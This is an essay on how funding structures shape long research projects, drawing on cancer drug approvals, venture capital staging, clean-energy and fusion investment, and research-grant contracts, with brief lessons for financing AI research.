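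Many cancer drugs have not been shown to extend survival. Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, examined 392 US cancer approvals between 2006 and January 2023. About 78 percent relied on a surrogate. Researchers later tested 147 of these for an effect on survival and found one in 38, or 26 percent. Some of the other trials may have been too small to detect a benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) looked at accelerated approvals alone and found a similar share, with significant survival results in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials.

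A surrogate that works for one cancer may fail for another. According to the Institute for Progress, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer based on this measure and later withdrew the approval, after further studies found no effect on survival.

Surrogates have failed in blood cancers too. *Targeting PI3Kδ in cancer* (2025) reviews a class of drugs that produced a response in 57 to 74 percent of patients and delayed the disease's progress, but didn't help them live longer than patients in the comparison groups. One of these drugs, idelalisib, lost its approval for two kinds of lymphoma in 2022, according to *Management of Gastro-Intestinal Toxicity of the Pi3 Kinase Inhibitor*. These failures came after the period that Budish and colleagues studied,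 when survival did improve along with research, but they show that a surrogate that worked for older drugs can't be trusted for every new one.

Early approval has still saved lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, who received drugs under accelerated approval. It estimates that these patients gained 76,164 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain, and more than half of the patients received drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit.

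The wide use of surrogates has not ended the focus on late-stage disease either. In the sample from Elbaz and colleagues, 85 percent of approvals were for metastatic or otherwise advanced cancer. One likely reason is that the usual surrogates, such as tumour shrinkage, give quick results mainly in patients with advanced disease. *Drug Development in Tissue-Agnostic Indications* cites an analysis which found that using tumour response as a surrogate saved 19 months and using delayed progression saved 11 months. Those savings are small compared with the 15-year difference between the two prostate cancer trials.

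### What carries over to AI

The blood cancer result is real-world support for the idea that interim evidence can draw investment into slow projects even when investors are no more patient. In AI, scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, can serve as such evidence. The failures of surrogates suggest that some of the money will go to methods that improve the scores and little else. Measurable proxies in safety research carry the same risk.

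AI has no equivalent of the FDA to decide which measurements count or to require a confirmatory trial. Developers can choose benchmarks their models do well on, and investors have to judge for themselves what the scores mean. Customers provide some check, because they can stop paying for a model that doesn't help them, but they can't test whether a method will eventually lead to general AI.

The patent explanation applies less well to AI. AI companies generally rely more on secrecy, speed and access to compute than on patents, so a long project doesn't use up legal protection the way a drug trial does. In the model, patent reform has no effect where companies don't need patents to protect their profits, but subsidies and better early measurements can still help if companies are too impatient.

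The largest difference between cancer drugs and general AI is when the delay occurs. A drug company in the model already has a compound and must decide whether to pay for years of trials before it can sell anything. An AI company can often sell a new model within months of training it. With a slow approach to general AI, most of the waiting comes before anyone has a working method. The estimate of 7 to 23 percent more investment for each year saved therefore doesn't apply to foundational AI research, because bringing a method to market faster would do little to help researchers find one sooner.

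## Venture capital: paying for research in rounds

A start-up with an unproven AI method often relies on venture capital to pay for the years before it has anything to sell. The life of its investors' funds and its own runway limit how long it has.

### The fund's clock and the start-up's clock

Pension funds, university endowments and other backers put money into a venture fund and expect the proceeds within the fund's life of about ten years. A few funds run for twenty. Barrot traces the fixed life to the first venture partnership, formed in 1958 and modeled on partnerships that drilled for oil or developed property. The deadline protects backers from managers who would rather keep the money. If the backers agree, managers can usually extend a fund by up to three years, one year at a time.

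In Barrot's sample, funds made two-thirds of their investments in their first three years. Half of their exits (sales of a stake through a takeover or a stock-market listing) came within the first six years. A company that joins a ten-year fund's portfolio in year three has about seven years to find a buyer for the fund's shares, while one that joins in year seven has about three.

Managers also have reasons to hurry within the ten years. They typically receive a fee of 2 percent a year, plus a fifth of the profits once the backers have earned a minimum return, usually about 8 percent a year. At that rate, $100 invested at the start has to grow to $147 by year five or $216 by year ten before the managers share in any profit. Venture firms also raise a new fund every three to five years, so they need successes to show long before the old fund closes.

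The start-up has less time. If it raises $15 million and spends $10 million a year, its money will last eighteen months. If raising the next round takes six months, the researchers have only a year to produce something that will persuade investors. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) quotes an email from the financial crisis, sent in October 2008, in which a partner at the venture firm Sequoia warned that any company with less than a year of cash was in trouble.

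A fund near its deadline does better with companies that outsiders can already judge. If it sells an unfinished project, other investors may offer too little because they know less about the research than the fund does. This knowledge gap narrows as results appear. In theory, the deadline wouldn't affect which companies the fund picks if it could always sell unfinished projects at a fair price.

### What investors gain by paying in stages

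Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 25 percent chance of being worth 300. Otherwise it is worth nothing. An investor who pays the full 100 at once loses 25 on average, because a quarter of 300 is 75.

Now suppose the first 10 pays for an experiment that shows whether the project will work. The investor spends the other 90 only if the result is positive, which happens one time in four, so the average gain is 0.25 × (300 − 90) − 10, or 42.5. The project is as likely to fail as before, but a failure now costs 10 instead of 100.

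Venture capital investors use staged financing, paying in instalments, mainly so that they can decide before each one whether to continue. The right to stop is valuable because failure is common. The funds in Barrot's sample wrote off 64 percent of their investments, sold 22 percent to other companies and took 14 percent public. They also paid early-stage companies in about 25 percent more rounds than later-stage ones.

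### What happens when the next round may not come

Each new round also adds financing risk, the chance that a sound project loses its next round because investors in general have withdrawn. If each round after the first experiment has a 70 percent chance of being available, whatever the results, a sound project that needs four more rounds has a 24 percent chance of getting all its money (0.7 to the fourth power). If it raises the same money in two larger rounds, the chance is 49 percent.

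The table shows how much this matters for the project above, assuming that a project that misses a round is worth nothing.

| How the investors pay | Chance that a sound project gets all its money | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at once | 100% | −25 |
| 10, with the other 90 guaranteed if the experiment succeeds | 100% | +42.5 |
| 10, then one round of 90 | 70% | +27 |
| 10, then two rounds of 45 | 49% | +13 |
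| 10, then four rounds of 22.5 | 24% | −2 |

If four more rounds followed the first, a sensible investor would refuse to pay even for the first experiment. The project would do best with one small payment followed by one large one, but only because a single cheap experiment is enough to show whether it will work.

Research rarely produces such a clear result so early. Suppose the same project has five stages that cost 20 each, with a test after each of the first four. It has about a 71 percent chance of passing each test, so its overall chance of success is still 25 percent. If funding is secure and investors can stop after any failed test, the project is worth about 19. If each later round of funding has only a 70 percent chance of being available, the project loses about 20 on average. Investors could reduce the number of rounds by paying for several stages at once, but if the team then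 keeps spending after a failed test, even the best grouping, 20 followed by 80, loses about 7 on average.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reach the same conclusion with a general model. Larger payments protect a company from a bad market but weaken the investors' ability to stop a failing project, so only a project that is unlikely to fail early can safely take all its money up front. They compare a coal power station, which uses proven technology and can raise all its money at the start, with a new kind of biofuel refinery, which needs a pilot plant and then a demonstration plant. Financing risk therefore does the most harm to the most innovative companies, even when every investor is rational.

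In the model, investors' fear that a start-up won't get later funding can also be self-fulfilling. If they expect others to refuse it money next year, they expect any buyer to offer less, since the start-up will have no alternative. The lower expected price can turn a good investment into a bad one, so they refuse to invest now. An investor with enough money for two rounds doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they would face the same poor prospects next year and would also stop, unless they had made a binding promise to continue. Without such a promise, a company that needs $5 million a year is safe only with an investor who can set aside about $50 million for it, enough to produce $5 million a year indefinitely at a 10 percent return.

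The model predicts that fewer companies will raise money in a bad market, but those that do will raise more relative to their spending. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report anecdotes from 2009 of investors who would fund a company only if it raised enough to last several years. A large round can therefore be a sign that investors fear a shortage of money later.

### Milestone tranches in biotech

In principle, a contract can remove financing risk while letting investors keep the right to stop. If the investors in the five-stage project promised to pay 20 after every passed test, whatever the state of the market, the project would again be worth about 19.

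Biotech investors use tranches this way. They might promise a drug start-up $60 million and pay $20 million at once, another $20 million when the regulator allows the first trial in people, and the last $20 million if that trial shows the drug is safe enough to continue.

Such contracts are workable because drug development follows standard phases that neither the company nor its investors devised. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a few people, Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit and a suitable dose, and Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Each phase ends with a recorded result, and both sides can roughly estimate the cost of the next one from similar trials. They can therefore write a condition into the contract before they know whether the company will meet it.

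The phases also help investors sell their shares before a drug goes on sale, since a larger company or stock market investors can value a good Phase 2 result. A ten-year fund can therefore back a drug that will take fifteen years, as long as someone will buy its stake before the fund ends.

Even in biotech, some results don't fit a contract. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a company that tests a compound in mice and may then move to primates, stop, or need more work on mice. A simple milestone works for the first two outcomes, but in the third the company has neither failed nor earned its next payment. They add that tranche contracts rarely cover more than one later round, and that investors find it hard to define clear milestones for very new projects. A tranche can therefore extend a start-up's funding horizon by about one round, but it seldom covers the rest of the research.

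An AI lab could agree to train a model of a certain size or reach a certain benchmark score, and its investors could check whether it had. These milestones suit the scaling of language models. Research on continual learning or the theory of agents has no agreed sequence of phases, so its investors would have to accept a vague milestone or pick a measurable one that may have little to do with the research goal.

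### Riskier research when money is plentiful

If financing risk deters experimental projects, investors should back more of them when money is easy to find. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tested this in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, using 12,285 US start-ups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They followed the companies until the end of 2010 and compared those first funded in busy ("hot") quarters with those first funded in quiet ones.

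| Outcome | First funding in a busy quarter | First funding in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents sought in the first three years, listed companies | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent, listed companies | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Fewer start-ups in the busy group listed, but listings alone were worth about $38 million per start-up in that group, compared with $26 million in the quiet one. Investor carelessness in busy quarters could explain more failures, but it would not explain larger successes.

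These raw figures mix different industries and years, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf adjusted for industry, year and features of the companies. They then compared a quarter at the 25th percentile of activity with one at the 75th. From the quieter quarter to the busier one, a start-up's chance of failure rose from 20 to 35 percent. Among companies that listed, value at listing rose by $54 million.

The same investors backed riskier companies when money was plentiful. The study compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet quarters to check whether the results came from different investors being active at different times, with careless newcomers causing the failures and experienced firms finding the big successes. In this comparison, the rise in failures was almost as large as before, and the rise in value was about a quarter smaller. The larger successes came mainly from experienced investors,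 those with at least five investments in the previous two years. For less experienced investors, the rise in value was small and could have been chance.

A boom might also begin because risky new technologies attract money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore looked at money that went into buyout funds five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established, profitable companies, so a new technology for start-ups shouldn't affect them much. But pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into buyout and venture funds together, so the two tend to grow at the same time. When they used only the part of venture activity that buyout money predicted, the effect on failure was slightly larger and the effect on value at listing about doubled. This is good evidence that plentiful money itself changes what investors choose, as long as buyout money doesn't also predict a general taste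 for risk two years later.

The estimated effect on failure depends heavily on the internet bubble. Without the start-ups from 1998 to 2000, it falls by more than half but doesn't disappear. The effect on value at listing hardly changes.

Booms also have drawbacks for the people who do the research. Bai (2025) finds in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* that start-up jobs created in hotter venture markets end sooner, and that people in them are more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years. Scientists, engineers and other technical staff who join during a boom also advance more slowly over the next two to five years. A boom can therefore fund an unusual project without keeping its team together for long.

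Venture funds usually lasted about ten years in both quiet and busy quarters, so fund life can't explain why investors took more risk in the busy ones. Barrot also finds that a fund's remaining time has less effect on its choices after the stock market has risen sharply, perhaps because its managers expect to sell young companies quickly. Investors who back new AI labs without products may likewise be confident about the next round rather than unusually patient. If so, a fall in the market could end that funding before the research is finished.

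### Which technologies suit this way of paying

Staging works best when investors can learn a lot from a cheap early experiment. Cloud computing made many such experiments cheaper because software start-ups could rent computers by the hour instead of buying them. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation*, describe how investors responded with a "spray and pray" approach, putting a little money into many start-ups with young, unproven founders and becoming less likely to pay for another round. The change was strongest in sectors where technology had cut the cost of starting a company.

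In the later version of their study, *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that this shift favoured innovations whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply. The share of innovation fell in complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. This could happen without investors becoming less patient, because software experiments became better value and made complex technologies look worse by comparison.

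Large language models fit only half of this description, because they are expensive to train but give early evidence of progress. By contrast, small trials of an unproven learning method may be cheap but reveal little about how it would work at full size.

Venture investment was narrow even before cloud computing. In the study of hot markets, software and internet companies made up 34 percent of the start-ups, biotech and health care another 20 percent, and industrial goods and materials only 2.5 percent, or 309 companies in twenty years. Of those 309, 20 percent failed, compared with 27 percent of all the start-ups. But the ones that listed had a median value of only $84 million, compared with $151 million for all listed companies. Investors who lose money on most of their companies need a few enormous successes, so a field with moderate risks and moderate rewards doesn't suit them.

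In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Lerner and Nanda argue that only a very narrow band of technologies meets venture investors' requirements, and that a fairly small number of investors shape where much of the money goes. If those investors share a view about which approach to AI is promising, a start-up with a different view has few other places to raise money.

Long projects can also push investors away from a field they know well. Barrot cites a 2011 survey by the US venture industry's association in which nearly 40 percent of firms had moved money away from companies working on treatments for major diseases because approval took so long. Agreed phases make biotech easier to finance in stages, but approval still takes a long time.

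### Do patient investors change research or choose it?

Companies with patient investors often produce more new work. The investors may have given them time for it, or may have picked companies already inclined to do it.

Barrot's study is strong evidence that the time a fund has left affects which companies it chooses. It covers 46,673 investments by 3,435 North American funds between 1980 and 2010, and it compares each fund with itself as its deadline approaches, so the result can't be explained by some funds simply preferring young companies. Between a fund's first and fourth years, the age of the companies it chose rose by 8 to 16 percent, and the number of earlier rounds they had raised rose by 11 to 15 percent. The estimates also account for the fund's past successes and the number of companies already in its portfolio. Funds that belong to large corporations or can reinvest their proceeds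 indefinitely usually have no fixed deadline, and Barrot found no such change among them.

The evidence that a fund's remaining time changes the research itself is weaker. Companies backed by a fund in its first year increased their patenting by 17 to 25 percent more than those backed by one in its fourth year, and other inventors cited their patents slightly more often. But their patenting was already growing faster before the fund invested. Once Barrot adjusts for a company's age, industry and location, the difference before the investment shrinks and the difference after it remains. The remaining time may therefore have some influence, but much of the gap probably arises because newer funds choose companies at a stage when patenting grows quickly anyway.

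Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, make a stronger case that investors influence innovation. They studied venture-backed companies that had listed on the stock market and measured each investor's tolerance for failure by how long it had kept funding earlier companies before writing them off. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, as measured by their patents and the impact of those patents. Tolerance mattered most for companies with a high risk of failure.

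Tian and Wang report that their results aren't explained by tolerant investors and innovative companies seeking each other out. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, the effect was much stronger when the investor arrived early, and it lasted for years after the company listed, when most venture investors had sold their shares. The lasting effect could mean that investors shaped the young companies' culture, as Tian and Wang think, or that founders who were ambitious from the beginning stayed that way after their investors left. The sample also leaves out companies that never listed, including those that tolerant investors funded for years without a return. The results can therefore show that tolerance goes with more innovation among successful companies, but not that it pays off overall.

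Whether investors change companies or only choose between them may not matter much for the direction of AI research. If a group with an unusual method can't start without venture money, an investor's choice decides whether anyone tries the method. That choice matters less if another investor will fund the group. A fund with three years left may turn away a young company that a newer fund with nine years left could back. Experienced venture firms often run several funds at once, and Barrot finds that remaining time affects their individual funds more than those of other firms, presumably because they can place a young company in a newer fund.

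Venture firms tend to raise money in waves, so in some periods most of the available funds are old. In those periods, companies were older on average when they first raised venture money. Barrot calls this result only suggestive, since fewer young companies may have been looking for money at the time. The pattern remained after an adjustment for the age of the companies that corporate and open-ended funds backed, which makes that explanation less likely.

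## Fusion and clean energy: long projects under different funders

In the mid-2000s, venture investors used their ten-year funds to pay for new solar panels, batteries and biofuels. Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017) found in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* that investors put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half of it. Annual investment rose from $1.75 billion in 2006 to over $5 billion in 2008, then fell to $2 billion by 2013. Founders started 75 clean-energy companies in 2007 and 24 in 2013.

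### Where the money went

An earlier version of the study, *Venture Capital and Cleantech* by Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), breaks down the returns. It uses a public database to find start-ups that raised their first major round between 2006 and 2011 and follows them to the end of 2014.

| Type of clean-energy company | Returned to first-round investors per dollar |
|---|---|
| Software, and devices that depend on it | About $3.50 |
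| Finance and installation of proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other services, such as recycling and energy audits | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 |
| Existing hardware combined in new ways | $0.05 |

New materials and processes lost the most money, over $600 million. The software result depends heavily on a few companies, above all Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Clean-energy companies that raised their first round in 2010 returned 45 percent a year with Nest and minus 23 percent without it.

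Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why companies based on new science did badly. Investors wanted to sell within three to five years, and the companies needed longer. Many spent hundreds of millions of dollars on factories while still developing the technology. They then had to compete with cheap fuel or ordinary silicon panels, at margins that left little for research. Finally, utilities and industrial companies seldom bought start-ups. An investor could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning whether a product might succeed, roughly ten times the cost of a comparable software experiment.

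Time was only one of these reasons, and may not have been decisive. Companies that financed solar farms used proven technology, yet they lost three-quarters of their investors' money. Companies that combined existing parts did worse than those inventing new materials. Medical start-ups also face long and expensive development, but large drug companies will buy one whose drug has passed an important trial. Six percent of the medical start-ups ended in a favourable sale, compared with under 4 percent of those in clean energy.

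The results also reflect a short horizon. About 90 percent of the start-ups had neither closed nor given their investors an exit by the end of 2014. Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or new funding, because venture investors usually do the same, but some of those companies could still have paid off later.

Newer figures suggest that few did. Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* (2026) draws on the accounts of 797 funds through 2025. The table covers their early-stage investments, before fund fees.

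| Year of first investment | Invested ($ billion) | Paid back per dollar | Paid back plus value still held, per dollar | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 6.2 | $0.60 | $0.70 | −3.2% |
| 2010–2014 | 2.6 | $1.50 | $1.70 | 8.9% |
| 2015–2019 | 3.3 | $0.80 | $1.50 | 11.0% |
| 2020–2024 | 3.0 | $0.10 | $1.60 | 19.5% |

Investments made during the boom have not recovered after more than fifteen years, although waiting can't help a company that has already closed for lack of money. The next group did much better with less than half as much capital, so some of the boom's losses probably came from too many investors competing for too few good companies. Makers of renewable-power equipment are an exception, since investments made in them between 2010 and 2014, across all stages, are worth only 30 cents on the dollar. But energy storage has returned 29 percent a year since 2000, so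 a company that makes a physical product isn't necessarily a bad investment.

### Funds with more time

Gaddy and colleagues concluded that clean energy needed other kinds of funder, including investors who could wait for decades. Bill Gates and nearly two dozen other investors launched Breakthrough Energy Ventures as such a fund in December 2016, with up to $1 billion (Korosec, *Bill Gates Is Heading a $1 Billion Clean Energy Venture Fund*, 2016). Startup Intros, a directory of investors, describes the fund's horizon as 20 years, twice the usual life of a venture fund. Breakthrough Energy Ventures later raised two more funds, of $1.25 billion and $839 million, according to Billionaires.Africa (2026).

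The firm has invested in more than 130 companies, including makers of long-duration batteries, building materials and fusion machines. Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update 2026* (2026) says these companies have raised about ten dollars for every dollar the firm put in. That ratio measures how well the firm attracts other investors, and the update gives no figure for the firm's own returns.

Its clearest success so far is Fervo Energy, which adapts drilling methods from the oil industry to produce geothermal power. When Fervo joined a fellowship programme for scientists starting companies in 2018, neither government nor private investors were funding its idea, according to the programme's head, quoted in Axios's *Fervo's IPO is a win for climate tech community* (2026). Fervo raised $1.89 billion when it went public in May 2026 and was valued at $10.4 billion on its first day of trading,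 according to Energy Connects' *Geothermal Firm Fervo Soars 35% After $1.89 Billion IPO* (2026).

However, Fervo took only eight years to get from the fellowship to the stock market, and several ordinary venture firms backed it. A ten-year fund could have waited that long. Fusion is a better test of a longer fund, because ten years after the launch of Breakthrough Energy Ventures, no fusion company sells electricity.

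The firm may have helped fusion more by sharing its knowledge than by being patient. It wrote a technical report of over 100 pages on the economics of a fusion reactor with a new kind of magnet, and shared it with other investors. Nearly a dozen major investors said the work had transformed their decision to invest in fusion, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Patient Capital Lazy Capital* (2024). This fits von Thadden's theory that investors who can judge unfinished work make long projects possible.

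A patient funder can still withdraw from part of the work. Breakthrough Energy also raised more than $1 billion for Catalyst, a separate fund to help build the first full-scale plants, which are often too expensive for venture investors and too unproven for lenders. Catalyst stopped making new investments after supporting ten start-ups, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Bill Gates' Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026).

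Specialist climate funds are generally having a poor fundraising year. Rozmaryn, in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* (2026), regards this as good news because other investors are now putting large sums into the same technologies. It may be good news for geothermal power, which already has customers, but less so for anyone developing a new material that needs ten more years in a laboratory.

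### One public machine and dozens of private ones

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. At the required temperature of about 100 million degrees, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container could hold. A tokamak holds the plasma in a ring with strong magnets and an electric current through the plasma. Researchers measure progress by Q, the fusion energy produced divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. A Q above 1 means net energy, though a power plant would need a much higher Q.

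ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, grew out of talks between the US and Soviet leaders in 1985. Seven members, including the European Union, the United States and China, signed the agreement to build it in 2006. They expected a first plasma in 2016 and a construction cost of about €5 billion. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and operation with deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039, and cost estimates now exceed €20 billion. A typical venture fund could not have survived such delays. Forty years after the first talks, the members are still paying for a machine that is meant to release ten times the power used to heat its plasma (a Q of 10) but won't sell any electricity.

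This commitment left less money for other machines. In 2012, as US contributions to ITER grew, the government proposed closing Alcator C-Mod, a small tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). C-Mod set a record for plasma pressure in its last experiments, in September 2016. The government had already dropped a different design, the "magnetic mirror", which holds plasma in a tube with stronger magnets at each end. In 1986 it shut down a $372 million mirror machine before anyone had run an experiment on it.

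Public money has still paid for more than tokamaks. Germany built a large stellarator, which uses twisted magnets so that it doesn't need a current in the plasma. The first machine to produce net fusion energy, in 2022, was a US government laser facility built mainly for nuclear weapons research. The narrow commitment to ITER tied up a large share of the money for fusion power, but it didn't make all public research narrow.

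Private companies have pursued a much wider range of designs. The table groups the designs listed in the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), a survey of 53 companies.

| Design | How it works | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Stellarator | Twisted magnets hold a ring of plasma | 9 |
| Laser | Laser pulses compress a small fuel target | 9 |
| Tokamak, including spherical types | Magnets and a current hold a ring of plasma | 7 |
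| Field-reversed configuration | Currents in the plasma create much of the magnetic field that holds it | 3 |
| Magnetised target | A machine squeezes plasma that a magnetic field already holds | 3 |
| Magnetic-electrostatic | Magnetic and electric fields hold the plasma together | 3 |
| Magnetic mirror | Stronger magnets close the ends of a tube | 3 |
| Z-pinch | A strong current makes the plasma squeeze itself | 2 |
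| Other designs | One company each | 12 |

Funding is concentrated in a few companies, but they aren't all building tokamaks. Three companies had raised more than $1 billion each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak, while TAE Technologies and Helion Energy use field-reversed configurations. All the fusion companies together had raised $9.77 billion, including about $795 million (8 percent) from governments.

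By July 2026 the total had reached $14.24 billion, including a record $4.48 billion in the previous twelve months, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Of the 56 companies in the association's 2026 survey, 48 percent used magnetic confinement, 21 percent used inertial confinement (mostly with lasers) and 14 percent combined the two. The four largest rounds listed funded a tokamak, a stellarator, a field-reversed configuration and a laser.

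ITER's member governments, the most patient funders, committed mainly to one design, while less patient venture investors paid for dozens. This seems to contradict the claim that short horizons narrow research, but the two kinds of funding also differ in how many people decide. ITER is so large that its members could afford only one, and they all had to agree on it. Venture investors choose separately, and a new company has a better chance of standing out with its own design, much as new AI labs have spread over several approaches. A government that funded twenty smaller projects for thirty years each might produce more variety than either.

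The private companies also depended on slower public work. Government laboratories and universities had studied tokamaks, stellarators, mirrors and pinches for decades before most of them existed. Graziano writes on Commonwealth's own blog, in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (2026), that C-Mod helped chart the company's path. Venture investors revived many options that public funders had neglected, but they rarely had to pay for the original discoveries.

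Private funders may also have narrowed the field by favoring projects with shorter timelines. Of 45 companies that gave the 2025 survey a date for their first commercially viable pilot plant, 35 expected it between 2030 and 2035 and only five after that. Investors seem willing to back almost any design if its founders promise a plant within about ten years. A founder who expected to need thirty would probably struggle to raise money, so such projects are likely to be missing from the table.

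### Two companies and their deadlines

Researchers from MIT founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2018. They planned to use a new superconducting tape that could make magnets much stronger, and so allow a tokamak far smaller than ITER. The company raised a little over $200 million to build and test one large magnet. The magnet worked in September 2021, and three months later investors put in $1.8 billion to build SPARC, a tokamak meant to produce net energy.

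Staged financing worked well here because the magnet was the main uncertainty in the plan, a test could settle it within three years, and investors could judge the value of a stronger magnet from the known physics of other tokamaks. Investors in the later rounds had less decisive evidence. The company raised $863 million in August 2025 and another $1 billion in July 2026, bringing its total to $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). It was building SPARC throughout that time, so investors had to judge progress in construction instead of a new result from the machine.

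Commonwealth has kept its original design, but the date for net energy has slipped. In 2021 it was aiming for 2025. In August 2026, Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), also on the company's blog, still described net energy as a future result. The company is already preparing its next machine. In September it announced its largest single order of superconducting tape, for power plants called ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

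General Fusion, a Canadian company founded in 2002, squeezes a magnetised ball of plasma with a wall of metal. In 2021 it planned a demonstration plant in England that would start running in 2025. In 2023 it turned to a smaller machine in Canada, Lawson Machine 26, which was supposed to reach the conditions for net energy by 2026.

The machine first squeezed a plasma with its lithium wall in April 2025. Within about a week, the company announced it was short of money. It laid off about a quarter of its staff and slowed work on the machine, but kept the machine and its goals. Investors provided $22 million that August, enough to continue on a smaller scale.

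Investors were still funding fusion, although this looks like financing risk. Fusion companies raised $2.64 billion in the year to July 2025, up 178 percent on the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025). These investors preferred other companies. They may have doubted the method after more than twenty years, or thought the compression test gave too little evidence about whether it would reach net energy.

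General Fusion listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2026 with $150 million in new funding and now expects to finish the Lawson programme in 2028, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). Before that, private investors had kept the company going for about two decades, much longer than a typical fund lasts, but only one funding round at a time.

| Goal | Date first announced | Position in 2026 |
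|---|---|---|
| ITER: first plasma | 2016 | Research to start in 2034 |
| Commonwealth: net energy from SPARC | 2025 | Not yet achieved in August |
| General Fusion: demonstration plant in England | 2025 | Not built |
| General Fusion: conditions for net energy | 2026 | Programme to finish in 2028 |

The companies' delays are so far much shorter than ITER's, though they have had less time to fall behind and the hardest steps are still ahead. The industry's forecasts have also hardly changed. In 2021, over two-thirds of companies expected fusion electricity to reach the grid in the 2030s, and in 2026, 71 percent expected it by then. Physics World interprets this as growing confidence, although companies that still name the same decade now have five fewer years to meet their forecast.

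The companies in the 2025 survey estimated that they would need over $77 billion in total to bring their first plants into operation, eight times what they had raised. The median estimate was about $700 million. Many companies will have to raise money again before they can show net energy, and investors may then favor designs that can be tested sooner over slower ones.

### Payment by milestone

Some funders now try to combine the variety of venture funding with more certainty about the next payment. Pacific Fusion, which plans to compress fuel with powerful electrical pulses, raised $900 million in its first major round, but its investors, like those in biotech, release the money in tranches as the company meets technical milestones.

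The US Department of Energy applies a similar idea with public money. In 2023 it chose eight companies for its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program and set aside $46 million for the first eighteen months. Two were working on tokamaks, two on stellarators, two on lasers, one on a magnetic mirror and one on a Z-pinch. Each company agreed on its own milestones with the department, which pays only after experts confirm that the company has met them. The government can therefore support rival designs without deciding in advance which is best, and it loses little money if a project fails.

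Such contracts are easier to write for fusion than for new ways of training AI, which lack agreed milestones. A fusion company can promise a magnet of a certain strength or a plasma of a certain temperature, and physicists broadly agree on how these bring a machine closer to net energy.

The payments are also small compared with the cost of the machines. In the Fusion Industry Association's survey, 20 companies reported sharing costs with a government. Most of their grants were worth $5 million to $15 million, and a couple could reach $100 million to $150 million if the company met its milestones. Because the US programme pays after the work is done, a company must first find enough money elsewhere to attempt it. A confirmed milestone can help the company raise its next round, but one that can't fund the attempt gets nothing from the programme, even if its design is good.

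## Research grants, tolerance for failure and AI's earlier funding cuts

A funder that pays only for confirmed milestones, as the US fusion programme does, encourages researchers to promise only what they already know how to do. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) works out how a funder should pay a researcher to try a new method when the funder can see whether the work succeeded but not which method the researcher used.

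### Why a new method needs room to fail

Suppose a researcher chooses between two methods each year. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it never does. The new method therefore has a 45 percent chance of success in the first year, so a researcher with only one year should use the familiar one. A researcher with two years can try the new method first, keep it if it works and switch to the familiar one if it doesn't. That plan produces 1.13 successes on average, compared with 1 for using the familiar method both years.

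The researcher's choice also depends on which results the funder rewards.

| What the funder rewards | Chance of the reward with the familiar method | Chance with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| A success in year one | 50% | 45% |
| A success in both years | 25% | 40.5% |
| A failure in year one | 50% | 55% |

A reward for early success favours the familiar method, even though the funder would gain from the new one. An equal bonus for every success would favour the new method, but only by 13 percent of one bonus, which may not cover the extra effort of learning it.

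Manso's best contract for encouraging new methods pays the researcher for two successes in a row, or for a failure in year one followed by a success in year two, but not for an early success alone. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is unlikely to succeed, an early failure can be the best sign that the researcher tried it, and the funder may even pay for the failure.

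All this requires a funder who can make a binding promise. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one when the researcher uses familiar methods, but it always costs the funder more when the methods are new. Sometimes the researcher won't explore new methods under any series of short contracts.

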